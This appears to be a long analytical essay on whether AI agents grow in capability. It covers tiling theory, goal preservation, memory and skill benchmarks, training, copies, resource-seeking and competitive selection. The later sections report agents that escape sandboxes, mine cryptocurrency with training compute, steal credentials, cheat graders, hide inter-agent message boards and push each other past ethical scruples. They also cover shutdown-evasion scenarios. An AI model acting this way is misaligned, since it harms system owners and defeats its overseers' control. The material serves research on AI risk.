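Logical induction is more realistic. As *Math for AI safety* explains, it gives each mathematical statement a price, as if it were a stock, and adjusts the prices while a slower process finds proofs. An agent can therefore be fairly confident about what a program will do before proving anything. Demski reports a limited tiling result for agents that reason this way. He has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because he thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough.

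A theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gives conditions under which an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It assumes that the agent has coherent beliefs and knows all their logical consequences. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the second assumption. If the agent loses at most ε of utility by misjudging what its future self will judge best, then no self-modification looks more than ε better than leaving itself unchanged. The agent can fully trust itself in the long run only if this loss shrinks towards zero as it learns, which the result does not guarantee.

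*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the theory of computation to derive further limits on an agent's ability to verify proposed changes to itself. These limits apply to methods meant to handle every possible change. Programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, so an agent could restrict itself to changes it can check. The paper also describes how an agent whose goals stay the same can get worse at achieving them if it judges its modifications by an imperfect measure of success.

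None of this prevents a neural network from helping to build another, since such systems act without proofs. The obstacle affects how certain an agent can be about its successor, and an agent willing to accept some risk may not need certainty.

### The timing problem

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a rational agent has reason to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep them. They mean instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Instrumental rationality doesn't determine which ends an agent should have.

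One of their critics illustrates the argument with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She spends the first day painting, as she should, but doesn't press the button. By the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has when she stops painting. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never instrumentally irrational.

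The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps that goal. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to throw away something you will need later, but make an exception when that thing is the goal itself, because the failure will come only after the goal has gone. The critic answers that instrumental irrationality means neglecting the necessary means, no matter when the failure comes. This seems the better view if having a goal means wanting a certain outcome, since the wall won't become blue just because Marian stops caring about it.

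Other readers of the online discussion put the dispute in terms of how an agent values the future. Let *V*₀ be its present values, *V*ₜ the values it will have at time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world then. An agent could try to maximise either of these totals:

Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ) or Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ).

Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for ten days, or change its goal on the first morning and make ten cakes a day instead. If it values everything by its original goal, keeping that goal is worth 100 and changing it is worth nothing. If it values each day's output by the goal it has that day, both choices are worth 100, provided each cake counts for as much as a paperclip did. An agent that uses the second measure might do even better by adopting a goal that is trivial to achieve.

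Whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates the future, not only on how intelligent it is. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent won't change its utility function if it judges the change by its current one and accepts only strict improvements. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that "hedonistic" agents, which judge the future by whatever utility function they will then have, do modify themselves.

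Southan replied that his argument is about what rationality permits, not what any agent will do. He agrees that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and that an AI might protect its goals for other reasons, such as resembling people. The timing problem therefore doesn't refute Gallow's result, since an agent can be biased towards keeping its desires even if dropping them isn't irrational.

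The argument also assumes that an agent who is rational at every moment is rational overall. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a writer may have a good reason to take each particular day off and still never write the book. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she makes no mistake on either day.

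### The growth that remains

Salib's reason to avoid retraining doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't mind losing its goals, so the timing problem, if it is sound, removes one obstacle to self-improvement. But it doesn't give the agent a new reason to improve itself, and an agent that drops a goal also loses any reason it had to gain capability for that goal.

For an agent that does protect its goals, Salib's argument applies most strongly to retraining and building new models, the improvements most likely to drive an intelligence explosion. Such an agent might still take the risk if it expected an enormous gain, faced replacement or had found a way to align its successor. The argument applies little to gathering money, computing power and tools, because these require no change to the agent's mind. An AI that followed Salib's advice could use the pause to gather them and work on alignment.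 Its competence might level off for a while, as he predicts, but it could have far more resources by the time it was ready to improve itself safely.

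## How agents gather skills, copies and resources in use

An agent can become much more capable without building a successor or changing its underlying model. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an assistant that debugs a large program over several sessions. Without memory, it has to relearn the program each session and may retry a fix that already caused a crash. With even a simple memory, it can recall which parts of the program cause problems and skip fixes that have failed. The memory makes the agent more competent even though the language model stays the same.

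The table compares five ways an agent can gain capability while in use. Memory, skills and training mostly add competence, and the other two add resources.

| Way of gaining | What goes in | What lasts between tasks | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Facts, preferences, records of past attempts | Notes or a searchable store | False or outdated notes, clutter |
| Skill library | Instructions, scripts, worked examples | Files the agent can load | Bad advice, skills the agent never opens |
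| Further training | Attempts and their scores | Changed parameters | Forgetting, faulty scores, altered goals |
| Copies | Computing power | Duplicates with the same memories | Running costs, shared mistakes |
| Money, computing power, access | Work, payment, requests or theft | Balances, accounts, permissions | Spending, expiry, people taking them back |

### Memory

A language model on its own retains nothing from one task to the next. It has only what training put into its parameters and the text in its context window, the limited amount it can read at once. A memory system saves something after each step or task and adds the relevant parts to later prompts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMemBench*, write the update as

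*m*′ = *U*(*m*, *o*, *a*, *y*),

where *m* is the old memory, *m*′ the new one, *o* what the agent observed, *a* what it did, *y* the feedback it received and *U* the rule for updating. The model's parameters don't appear, so the agent can learn while they stay fixed.

Wang and colleagues compared 15 memory methods on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. On questions about long conversation histories, the model got 32 per cent right when it read the text directly, 52 per cent with the best memory method and 11 per cent with the worst. The methods did badly when later statements contradicted earlier ones and the agent had to revise what it had stored. On the simpler questions of this kind, the model scored 65 per cent without a memory system and at most 54 per cent with one. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model that read everything directly, scored 83 per cent on the conversations and 96 per cent on the contradictions.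 Memory helped most when tasks were hard or the current context lacked enough information.

Deciding what to remember is hard too. An agent may succeed despite poor reasoning, or fail because it carried out a good plan badly, so a note of what worked can record the wrong lesson. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that kept adding notes without consolidating them improved at first but eventually did worse than an agent with no memory.

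A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. In the model, *n* notes add 20(1 − 0.9^*n*) percentage points to an agent's success rate, so each new note adds less than the last because later notes mostly repeat earlier ones. Each note also lowers the rate by 0.2 points by crowding the prompt or misleading the agent. The net gain peaks at 13.6 points with about 22 notes and falls to zero at 100. With 150 notes, the success rate is 10 points lower than with none. Song and colleagues' remedy is to compare several attempts at the same task to find the decisions that mattered, merge notes that overlap, and state when each one applies. Their method helped both strong and weaker models.

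An agent's average score can also hide forgetting. If an agent gains 30 points on invoices and loses 10 on contracts, its average over the two still rises. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring separately how well an agent does on tasks as they arrive, how well it does on unseen tasks, whether new experience improves its handling of old tasks, and how much it forgets.

### Skill libraries

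Developers now use "skill" to mean a folder of instructions for a type of task, often with scripts, templates and worked examples. An agent loads the skill when it seems relevant. Because a skill consists of ordinary files, other models can use it too, so it can outlast the model that first used it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, collected about two million skills that people had shared.

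They then tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that experts had selected. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Skills helped most in natural science and least in mathematics, perhaps because models already know more of the methods that mathematics requires. Skills could also make up for a weaker model. In the same harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 44.7 per cent of the tasks with skills, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1 per cent without them.

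The results were much worse when agents wrote their own skills. On the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested, pass rates fell 8.1 to 11.5 points below those of agents with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written. Others spent effort on writing skills that they could have spent on the task, or followed wrong instructions that they had stated confidently. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the test. It also reports that skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks, in one case by 39.3 points. This typically happened because the model already did the task well and the skill gave conflicting advice. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the set of tasks changed between versions, and so did the instructions for some tasks that stayed. The larger losses in the newer version therefore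 don't show that agents have become worse at writing skills.

The agents wrote these skills before they attempted the task, so they could include only what they already knew, and it isn't surprising that they gained nothing. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that agents build up their own competence. A fairer test would let them write skills after some practice. *Metis* (2026) uses such a test, in which an agent may draw only on lessons from earlier tasks. It compares lessons stored as text with lessons stored as programs the agent can run. Text took far fewer resources to produce and carried over to new tasks more reliably, since the agent can adapt written advice to a new case, whereas a program does the same thing every time.

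### Training on experience

Training stores experience in the model's parameters, so the agent doesn't have to look it up. It also takes more resources than writing a note, and usually only developers can do it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME. The team built programming tasks with automatic tests, had various agents attempt them, and kept the successful attempts as training material. Stronger models, including Claude, supplied many of the examples, so one model's experience can make a different model more competent. ROME then learned from its own scored attempts through reinforcement learning.

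Most of the difficulty is in the scoring. If a test accepts a faulty program, training teaches the agent to write more like it. The team therefore put candidate examples through four checks: simple rules to catch malformed commands, a language model to judge relevance, a rerun in an isolated environment, and human inspection of a sample. Even correct examples made the agent less efficient and worse at using tools if their reasoning was long, repetitive or contradictory.

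Training on new tasks can also make a network worse at old ones, a problem researchers have studied for decades. A bad habit in the parameters is much harder to find than a bad note, which is easy to delete. Salib's argument also suggests that an agent that cares about its goals has more reason to avoid retraining than to avoid writing notes.

### Copies

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with more computing power:

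- It can take in and produce information faster.
- It can think faster, or pursue more lines of thought at once.
- It can have a much larger working memory.
- It can move from one computer to another.
- It can make perfect copies of itself, including its memories.
- Its copies can share what they learn in far more detail than people can.

Copying an agent's memories removes the need to train each new copy. A company that takes a year to teach one employee how its accounts work needs about another year to teach the next. Once an agent has learned the accounts, the company can have fifty such agents the same afternoon and shut down forty-nine when the work is done. Besides exchanging notes, copies with the same network can each work out how their own experience should change their parameters, and then all adopt the average change.

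Copying saves time more than it saves computing power. If a hundred copies each do one task an hour and share their lessons, every copy has a hundred lessons after an hour. A single agent would need a hundred hours to learn as much, but would use about the same total computing power. Copying is therefore most useful when an agent has little time or has computing power to spare.

Genewein and colleagues also warn that watching someone else act may not be enough to learn how to act. For example, a log may show an agent skipping a safety check on certain days because a supervisor had already done it. If the log doesn't include the supervisor's check, a copy that learns from the log might skip the check even when nobody else has done it. Identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes, and one copy's false note can mislead all the others.

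### Asking for more than the task needs

An agent can use more money, computing power or access without learning anything, and these resources are useful for many different tasks. But money runs out, and people can close accounts or cancel permissions. In ordinary use, people decide how much of each resource an agent gets, so an agent that spends the budget its user gave it has gained resources without showing any tendency to seek them.

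It is harder to establish whether present models seek resources nobody asked them to seek. In the experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the shortcuts agents took helped with the assigned job. The evidence for broader resource-seeking comes from written scenarios and a few incidents in real computer systems.

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark published by He et al. (2025), has 76 scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, gaining unauthorised access and self-replication. The tested model answers each scenario once, and a second model judges whether the answer proposes or endorses such behaviour. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) used the benchmark to test how far a short addition to the prompt could change the results. One version told the model to prioritise completing its objective without interruption and to keep control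 of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent, accept being overridden, and not resist shutdown or copy itself. Hoscilowicz tried both on six versions of the open model Qwen3, in two sizes (4B and 30B).

| Qwen3 version | Answers with such behaviour when encouraged | When discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before instruction training | 66% | 24% |
| 4B, instruction-trained | 72% | 4% |
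| 4B, trained for long reasoning | 82% | 10% |
| 30B, before instruction training | 60% | 25% |
| 30B, instruction-trained | 82% | 3% |
| 30B, trained for long reasoning | 73% | 4% |

The additions had a very large effect, especially on models trained to follow instructions. Hoscilowicz concludes that greater capability need not make a model harder to steer, since the larger trained models had slightly lower rates than the smaller ones when discouraged. That difference is weak evidence, because for the instruction-trained models the percentages correspond to two answers out of 71 for the larger model and three for the smaller one. Hoscilowicz advises readers to ignore differences of a few percentage points.

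The prompt also encouraged the models to keep control of resources, so the high rates aren't evidence that they seek resources unprompted. Both versions of the prompt pushed the models in some direction, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do without that influence. It mainly shows that the models can describe seeking resources and that a few words in the prompt largely determine whether they do.

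Role-played scenarios of this kind are still useful because they are safe and cheap to run. A model that readily writes a plan for copying itself evidently has the knowledge that step 2 of the argument for growth requires, which is that copies could be useful. But the model doesn't have to find a real server, get past a real login or keep at the plan for days. It may also treat the scenario as fiction and write what a machine in such a story would do. A low rate of such plans may be misleading too, since the incentives to make them can be less obvious in real work.

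### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The team that trained ROME found that the agent had diverted processors meant for training to cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. In another case, it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Its tasks did not include or require either action. The team began investigating after Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like mining. They first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting, but the violations recurred in different runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

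*Let It Flow* calls behaviors such as the agent's cryptocurrency mining "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase combines two explanations. The mining was instrumental if the agent did it because the money would help with something else, and a side effect if the agent was only trying things out or repeating patterns from its training data. The paper's account fits the second explanation at least as well, since it doesn't describe the agent collecting any money, saving it or spending it on a task, and the mining took computing power away from the agent's own training.

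The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent can take resources without instructions, but poor evidence that it wanted them. An agent with a standing tendency to seek resources would acquire them in many unrelated tasks, including tasks it could easily finish without them, and would keep them for later use. The mining partly fits this description, because it recurred and the tasks didn't need it, but there is no sign in the account that the agent kept anything for later.

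### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Imas and colleagues cite as a failure of coordination, is stronger evidence. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It said they had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, such as passwords and access keys. The company found no sign that the agents had altered its public models.

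The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. They broke out of their isolated environment to look for solutions on the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems because they inferred that the solutions might be there. In its first account, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. If that is right, they gained access as a side effect of pursuing a narrow task.

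OpenAI's longer account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), complicates this. According to OpenAI, communication between the agents often began when one of them saved a note to itself. Other agents found the notes and realised that they could use the same place to talk. They shared discoveries, took over one another's unfinished work, and pooled computing power that OpenAI had assigned to separate tests. They also divided the work, with some looking for weaknesses and others for credentials. OpenAI wrote that this made them far more capable than any one of them would have been alone. The agents gained this capability during testing through cooperation and stolen access, without redesigning themselves.

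The gains were also hard to take away. OpenAI's security team had already removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service that hosted the messages, which erased them. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access.

At first the agents were trying to do well on the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's own version made no such check, so the additional break-ins did not improve their scores.

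Some agents then stopped considering what would help with their own task and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noted in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. This is the closest either incident came to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because the agents sought broadly useful resources before they had a particular use for them. But several agents left the message board because they considered the activity unethical, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others gave up their scruples easily. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go.

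The behaviour also began before this test. During training in May, agents left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission, in environments where OpenAI had enabled neither. Over one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages came from training agents to work in teams. The most likely explanation is therefore that agents learned to look for extra access and help when a task is hard. This habit would extend beyond one test, but would not amount to seeking resources in every task.

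How often agents behave this way also depends heavily on the setting. The agents ran with reduced safeguards and used an unusually large amount of reasoning. OpenAI later tested whether a model would compromise computer systems while attempting the same kind of task. It found that the rate of such behaviour could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This agrees with Hoscilowicz's finding that prompts matter a great deal, and it is based on what agents did rather than what they wrote. A hundredfold reduction may still leave a serious problem at scale. If the rate fell from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a million runs would produce about a thousand attempts.

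## How training and competition select for capability

If one AI model fixes more bugs than another, companies will usually buy more of it. Its developer can then afford to train a better successor, and customers may give the successor access to more of their systems. Capability rises at each stage, even if neither model has the goal of increasing it.

This kind of growth can occur without any single agent improving. Suppose two translation models each have half the market, and score 60 and 80 on a test of quality. Over a year, the number of copies of the better model triples while the other's stays the same. The better model now has three-quarters of the market, so the average score has risen from 70 to 75, but neither model has changed. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, begins with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides such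 a change into two parts:

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*).

Here *z* is a system's score, *z*′ is its successors' score, *f* is the number of successors it leaves and *F* is the average of *f*. The first term, a covariance, measures the extent to which higher-scoring systems leave more successors. In the example it is 5. The second term is the average change in score from a system to its successors, weighted by the number of successors. It is 0 in the example, but if both developers had also improved their models by 2 points, it would be 2 and the average score would have reached 77. An agent's own efforts to improve can appear only in the second term, together with any changes its developers make to it.

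### Training pressure

Training also selects among a single model's habits, because it strengthens whatever led to a high score. Suppose a coding model checks its work on 10 per cent of its attempts. It succeeds on 60 per cent of the attempts it checks and 50 per cent of the others. If each round of training multiplies the weights of checking and not checking by their success rates, the odds of checking rise by a factor of 1.2 per round. After 20 rounds, the model checks its work on 81 per cent of its attempts.

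A model could learn to ask for extra computing power in the same way, if asking raised its score and carried no penalty. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describes a real case in which training reinforced the agents' habit of searching for hidden files. Developers can also train against such a habit, for example by deducting points for the computing power a model uses.

Yudkowsky and Bagiński expect any powerful agent to have been heavily optimised by its makers or by itself. They describe one possible exception, in which developers could create a powerful agent by running known algorithms on a great deal of computing power, then somehow prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. They expect the second step to be harder, because the agent would have to accept the restriction or be unable to get around it.

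Today's language models mostly support the claim about makers. Their basic algorithms are well known, but training heavily optimises billions of parameters for better performance. The result depends on what the developers score, though. A model trained only to summarise legal documents might become excellent at that and no better at earning money. The thesis matters more for models trained on many kinds of task, since they are more likely to acquire skills that also help in gaining resources.

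### Pressure towards consistency

David Krueger's forum post on "convergent rationality" considers a stronger possibility, that systems become more rational and more like agents without limit as their capability grows. If this thesis is right, a system that can learn but can consider only a narrow range of explanations for what it sees would tend to widen that range, given enough computing power and experience. It might do so by using outside resources and eventually by modifying itself. Krueger thought the thesis too imprecise to accept or reject.

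Coherence arguments suggest a possible mechanism. They extend Omohundro's point that inconsistent preferences can make an agent lose things it values, as with the driver who circles between three cities. Suppose an agent rents one of three servers, which rank as follows.

| Server | Speed | Memory | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

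The agent prefers whichever of two servers is better on at least two of the three features. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with C and pays a $1 fee to switch to B, another to switch to A and a third to switch back to C. It now has the server it started with and $3 less. This is called a money pump, because a dealer could repeat the cycle a hundred times and collect $300.

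The agent could avoid this by giving each server a single score and choosing the highest. When outcomes are uncertain, it could do the same by maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Many writers on alignment have inferred that advanced agents will behave this way and will therefore pursue goals persistently and seek resources.

The researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to those twitches and 0 to everything else. Knowing that an agent maximises expected utility therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.

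Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She imagines an assistant that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it chooses, although an observer could also explain its choices by supposing that it just likes that sequence of purchases.

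Grace writes that such a change could happen if the agent corrected itself, its makers corrected it, or more consistent agents outcompeted it. She expects the resulting agent to pursue much the same things with less waste, and therefore more forcefully. A company that alternates between three chief executives with different plans, for example, spends much of its effort undoing earlier work. But she does not know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and observes that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that there is some pressure towards consistency, provided the system is already at least slightly goal-directed.

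*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. But it doesn't show that an agent will lose anything if its preferences fail to meet one of them.

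One of the conditions is completeness, which requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. Many people would still have no preference, so their preferences are incomplete.

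A dealer might try to exploit this by first offering the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar, then offering the egg alone in exchange for the album. Someone who accepted both trades would lose a dollar. They can avoid the loss by refusing any option they like less than one they have already turned down. They would then refuse the second trade and keep the album, because they have already given up the egg with the dollar. Following this rule never requires them to act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences contain no cycles, they know which trades are coming and they can reason backwards from the last one. Thornley adds that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three conditions also assume completeness.

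His argument refutes the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses, but it leaves some reasons for an agent to become more consistent. The agent with the servers has a definite preference between each pair, and it loses money if it considers only one trade at a time. It may still be able to protect itself without consistent preferences, because if it foresees the three offers, it can switch to B and decline the rest.

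Inconsistent preferences may also do little harm in practice, as Bostrom argued about inconsistent beliefs. If three directors ranked three plans the way the table's columns rank the servers, their majority votes would produce the same cycle. Companies with voting boards still survive in competitive markets, presumably because rivals can seldom exploit such cycles. A dishonest dealer could more easily cheat a perfectly consistent agent by giving it false information than exploit a cycle in an inconsistent agent's preferences. Developers with a limited budget might therefore do better to improve an agent's knowledge of markets than to remove every inconsistency.

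Training and competition should remove the inconsistencies that lower an agent's performance and leave many of the others. This would make the agent more competent, but only by a limited amount. If an agent wastes 10 per cent of its effort on conflicting preferences, eliminating all the waste increases its output by about 11 per cent, and any further growth would have to come from something else.

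### Competition between AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends the argument from training to markets and military rivalry. Natural selection can happen without genes, because it requires only that members of a population differ, that later members resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. AI models broadly meet all three conditions, though not in the way animals do.

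| Condition | How AI models meet it | How they differ from animals |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Companies train different models, and users adapt them with prompts, tools and further training | Developers choose many of the changes deliberately |
| Inheritance | New models reuse earlier designs, data and training environments | Good ideas also spread between rival companies' models |
| Differential success | Customers use some models more than others, and developers build on what worked | People decide which models to run |

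Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that are useful, that merely appear useful, or that are hard to switch off. A company choosing between two otherwise similar systems is more likely to keep the one its daily operations depend on. He also argues that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will generally outperform it. This advantage depends on weak enforcement, because fines and lost customers could easily outweigh the gains from breaking the law. Competition can still favour performance over other qualities that people value. Hendrycks points out that developers moved from programs such as Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that worked better but were harder to understand.

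*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly the result depends on what the market pays for. The researchers put twenty agents in a market and asked them to solve a difficult arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

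In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, or small piece of text, that they produced. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. An agent that used 309 tokens a round would go bankrupt after five rounds, while one that used 160 would last until the seventeenth. Agents needed to write out their working to get the right answer, so instructions that discouraged long answers also made them less accurate, even though the market didn't penalise accuracy.

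Pilgrim and colleagues repeated each version ten times and added a third, in which they replaced agents at random. Accuracy in the third version rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions may have improved accuracy even without selection. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the market that punished errors than in the random version, and significantly lower in the market that charged for tokens.

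The population became much more accurate in one market and much less accurate in the other because different instructions survived. No agent in the experiment learned anything. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and didn't know the rules of the market, and the underlying model never changed. Real customers usually care about both quality and price, so competition could make AI systems more capable in general while making some of them cheaper and worse.

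Selection becomes harder to predict once AI systems design their own successors. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, while the programs design those descendants. Success may not increase over time, because a successful program might design a worse one, which designs a worse one still. In the long run, the program with the most successful line of descendants wins, and it may not be the most successful program today. For instance, if two lines each start with one program, a line that triples once and then only replaces itself will have 3 programs after five generations, while a line that doubles every generation will have 32.

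Harris proves that success converges on the highest level the programs can reach if success has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Companies can achieve something similar by keeping an old model's files and continuing to use it if its successor is worse. Even then, "success" means getting more computing power from people, which is not the same as being capable. If deceiving human evaluators brings a program more computing power, selection in the model favours deception as well as capability. Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement.

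Evolution without people controlling the computing power is much further off. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small models that reproduced with inherited variation and became better at replicating under selection. They relied on their surroundings to run and train them, much as a virus relies on a cell. The one real large language model in the tests, among the smallest available, couldn't pass on its full competence within the experiment's budget. The paper notes that a lineage that learns to copy itself perfectly stops evolving, because it no longer produces variation, and describes competition between lineages for computing power and energy as "still far off".

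### Task performance and persistence

Drexler's point that developers select models for performing tasks, not for surviving, also counts against Hendrycks's expectation that competition will favour systems that preserve themselves. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Drexler adds that, unlike an animal that dies without offspring, a discarded version of a model can still contribute to later ones, because training uses its errors to find better parameters.

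He compares AI to domestic animals. Breeding made dairy cattle produce far more milk than their wild ancestors without making any cow seek higher production. It also made them less able to live in the wild, and they need people to manage them. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* likewise argues that we shouldn't expect AI systems to have a survival instinct unless we breed them under blind selection.

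Drexler also points out that a fleet of robots pooling their experience would become more competent without any robot needing to protect itself, even if the owner regularly scrapped individual robots.

Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models may reproduce the desire to live and gain power in some situations, because they learn from text by people who have it. Reinforcement learning and some system designs can also produce agents that pursue goals or try to preserve themselves. Drexler argues that he needs to show only that some highly capable systems can avoid such behaviour, while his opponents must show that all will develop dangerous goals. Showing this would refute the claim that capability always brings such goals, but it would not be enough to predict which systems will become common, because companies might find the more persistent ones more useful.

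Soares (2023) gives a reason to expect this in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A long project in the real world runs into many unexpected obstacles. To finish it, a system has to keep finding new ways to reach the same target. Soares calls this "wanting" the target, whatever is happening inside the system.

Long tasks could select for such tenacity. Suppose one agent has a 1 per cent chance of abandoning its task at each obstacle, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance. On a task with five obstacles, the first finishes about 95 per cent of the time and the second about 99.5 per cent, so a developer might hardly notice the difference. On a task with 500 obstacles, the first finishes less than 1 per cent of the time and the second about 61 per cent. As developers train agents on longer tasks, they have much more reason to favour the tenacious one.

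An agent may learn to pursue a different target from the one its developers intended, as in the CoinRun experiment. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that evolution gave people a separate desire for hot meals instead of a single desire for descendants. Soares adds that people later invented birth control, which showed that they had never been aiming at descendants as such.

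In the comments on Soares's post, Paul Christiano objected that a system can complete long tasks without lasting wants of its own. A user could ask it at each step which action would best achieve X, then ask the same question about Y the next day. The system would adapt to each obstacle, but the user would choose its target. Another commenter replied that the user's software might ask these questions automatically, and the software and model together could then behave like an agent that wants X. Developers would also have an incentive to give this system more freedom, since it would work faster without waiting for a person.

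Christiano's objection shows that long tasks don't require a model with permanent goals. Soares's argument still applies to the combined system while the task lasts, and a five-year project could give it time to gather considerable resources. Whether it would also resist being switched off depends partly on how developers score interruptions. If every unfinished task counts as a failure, training rewards anything the agent can do to avoid being stopped, but developers can remove that incentive by giving full marks for stopping promptly on request.

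## Which constraints would stop an agent from gaining capability

Constraints on an agent's growth in capability include a full reward for stopping on request, a short deadline, a locked server and a lack of interest in money. The list has no obvious end, so someone could defend the claim that advanced agents gain capability "unless constrained" against any evidence, by finding a constraint whenever an agent fails to do so.

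### Whether the exceptions leave anything to test

Philosophers of science have the same trouble with laws that hold only "other things being equal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), many such laws are false if taken strictly, but once hedged they seem to be untestable and to lack a clear meaning. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, discuss the claim that a price always rises when demand rises and supply stays the same. Natural disasters and sudden irrationality can break this rule. An economist could list them as exceptions but would never finish the list, and a catch-all exception for "anything else that interferes" would make the rule compatible with every price.

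In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that explains data only after the fact and never makes clear predictions. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, and they are criticizing a theory about AI motives rather than growth. But the same criticism would be fair against anyone who counted every growing agent as confirmation that agents tend to gain capability, and every stagnant one as constrained.

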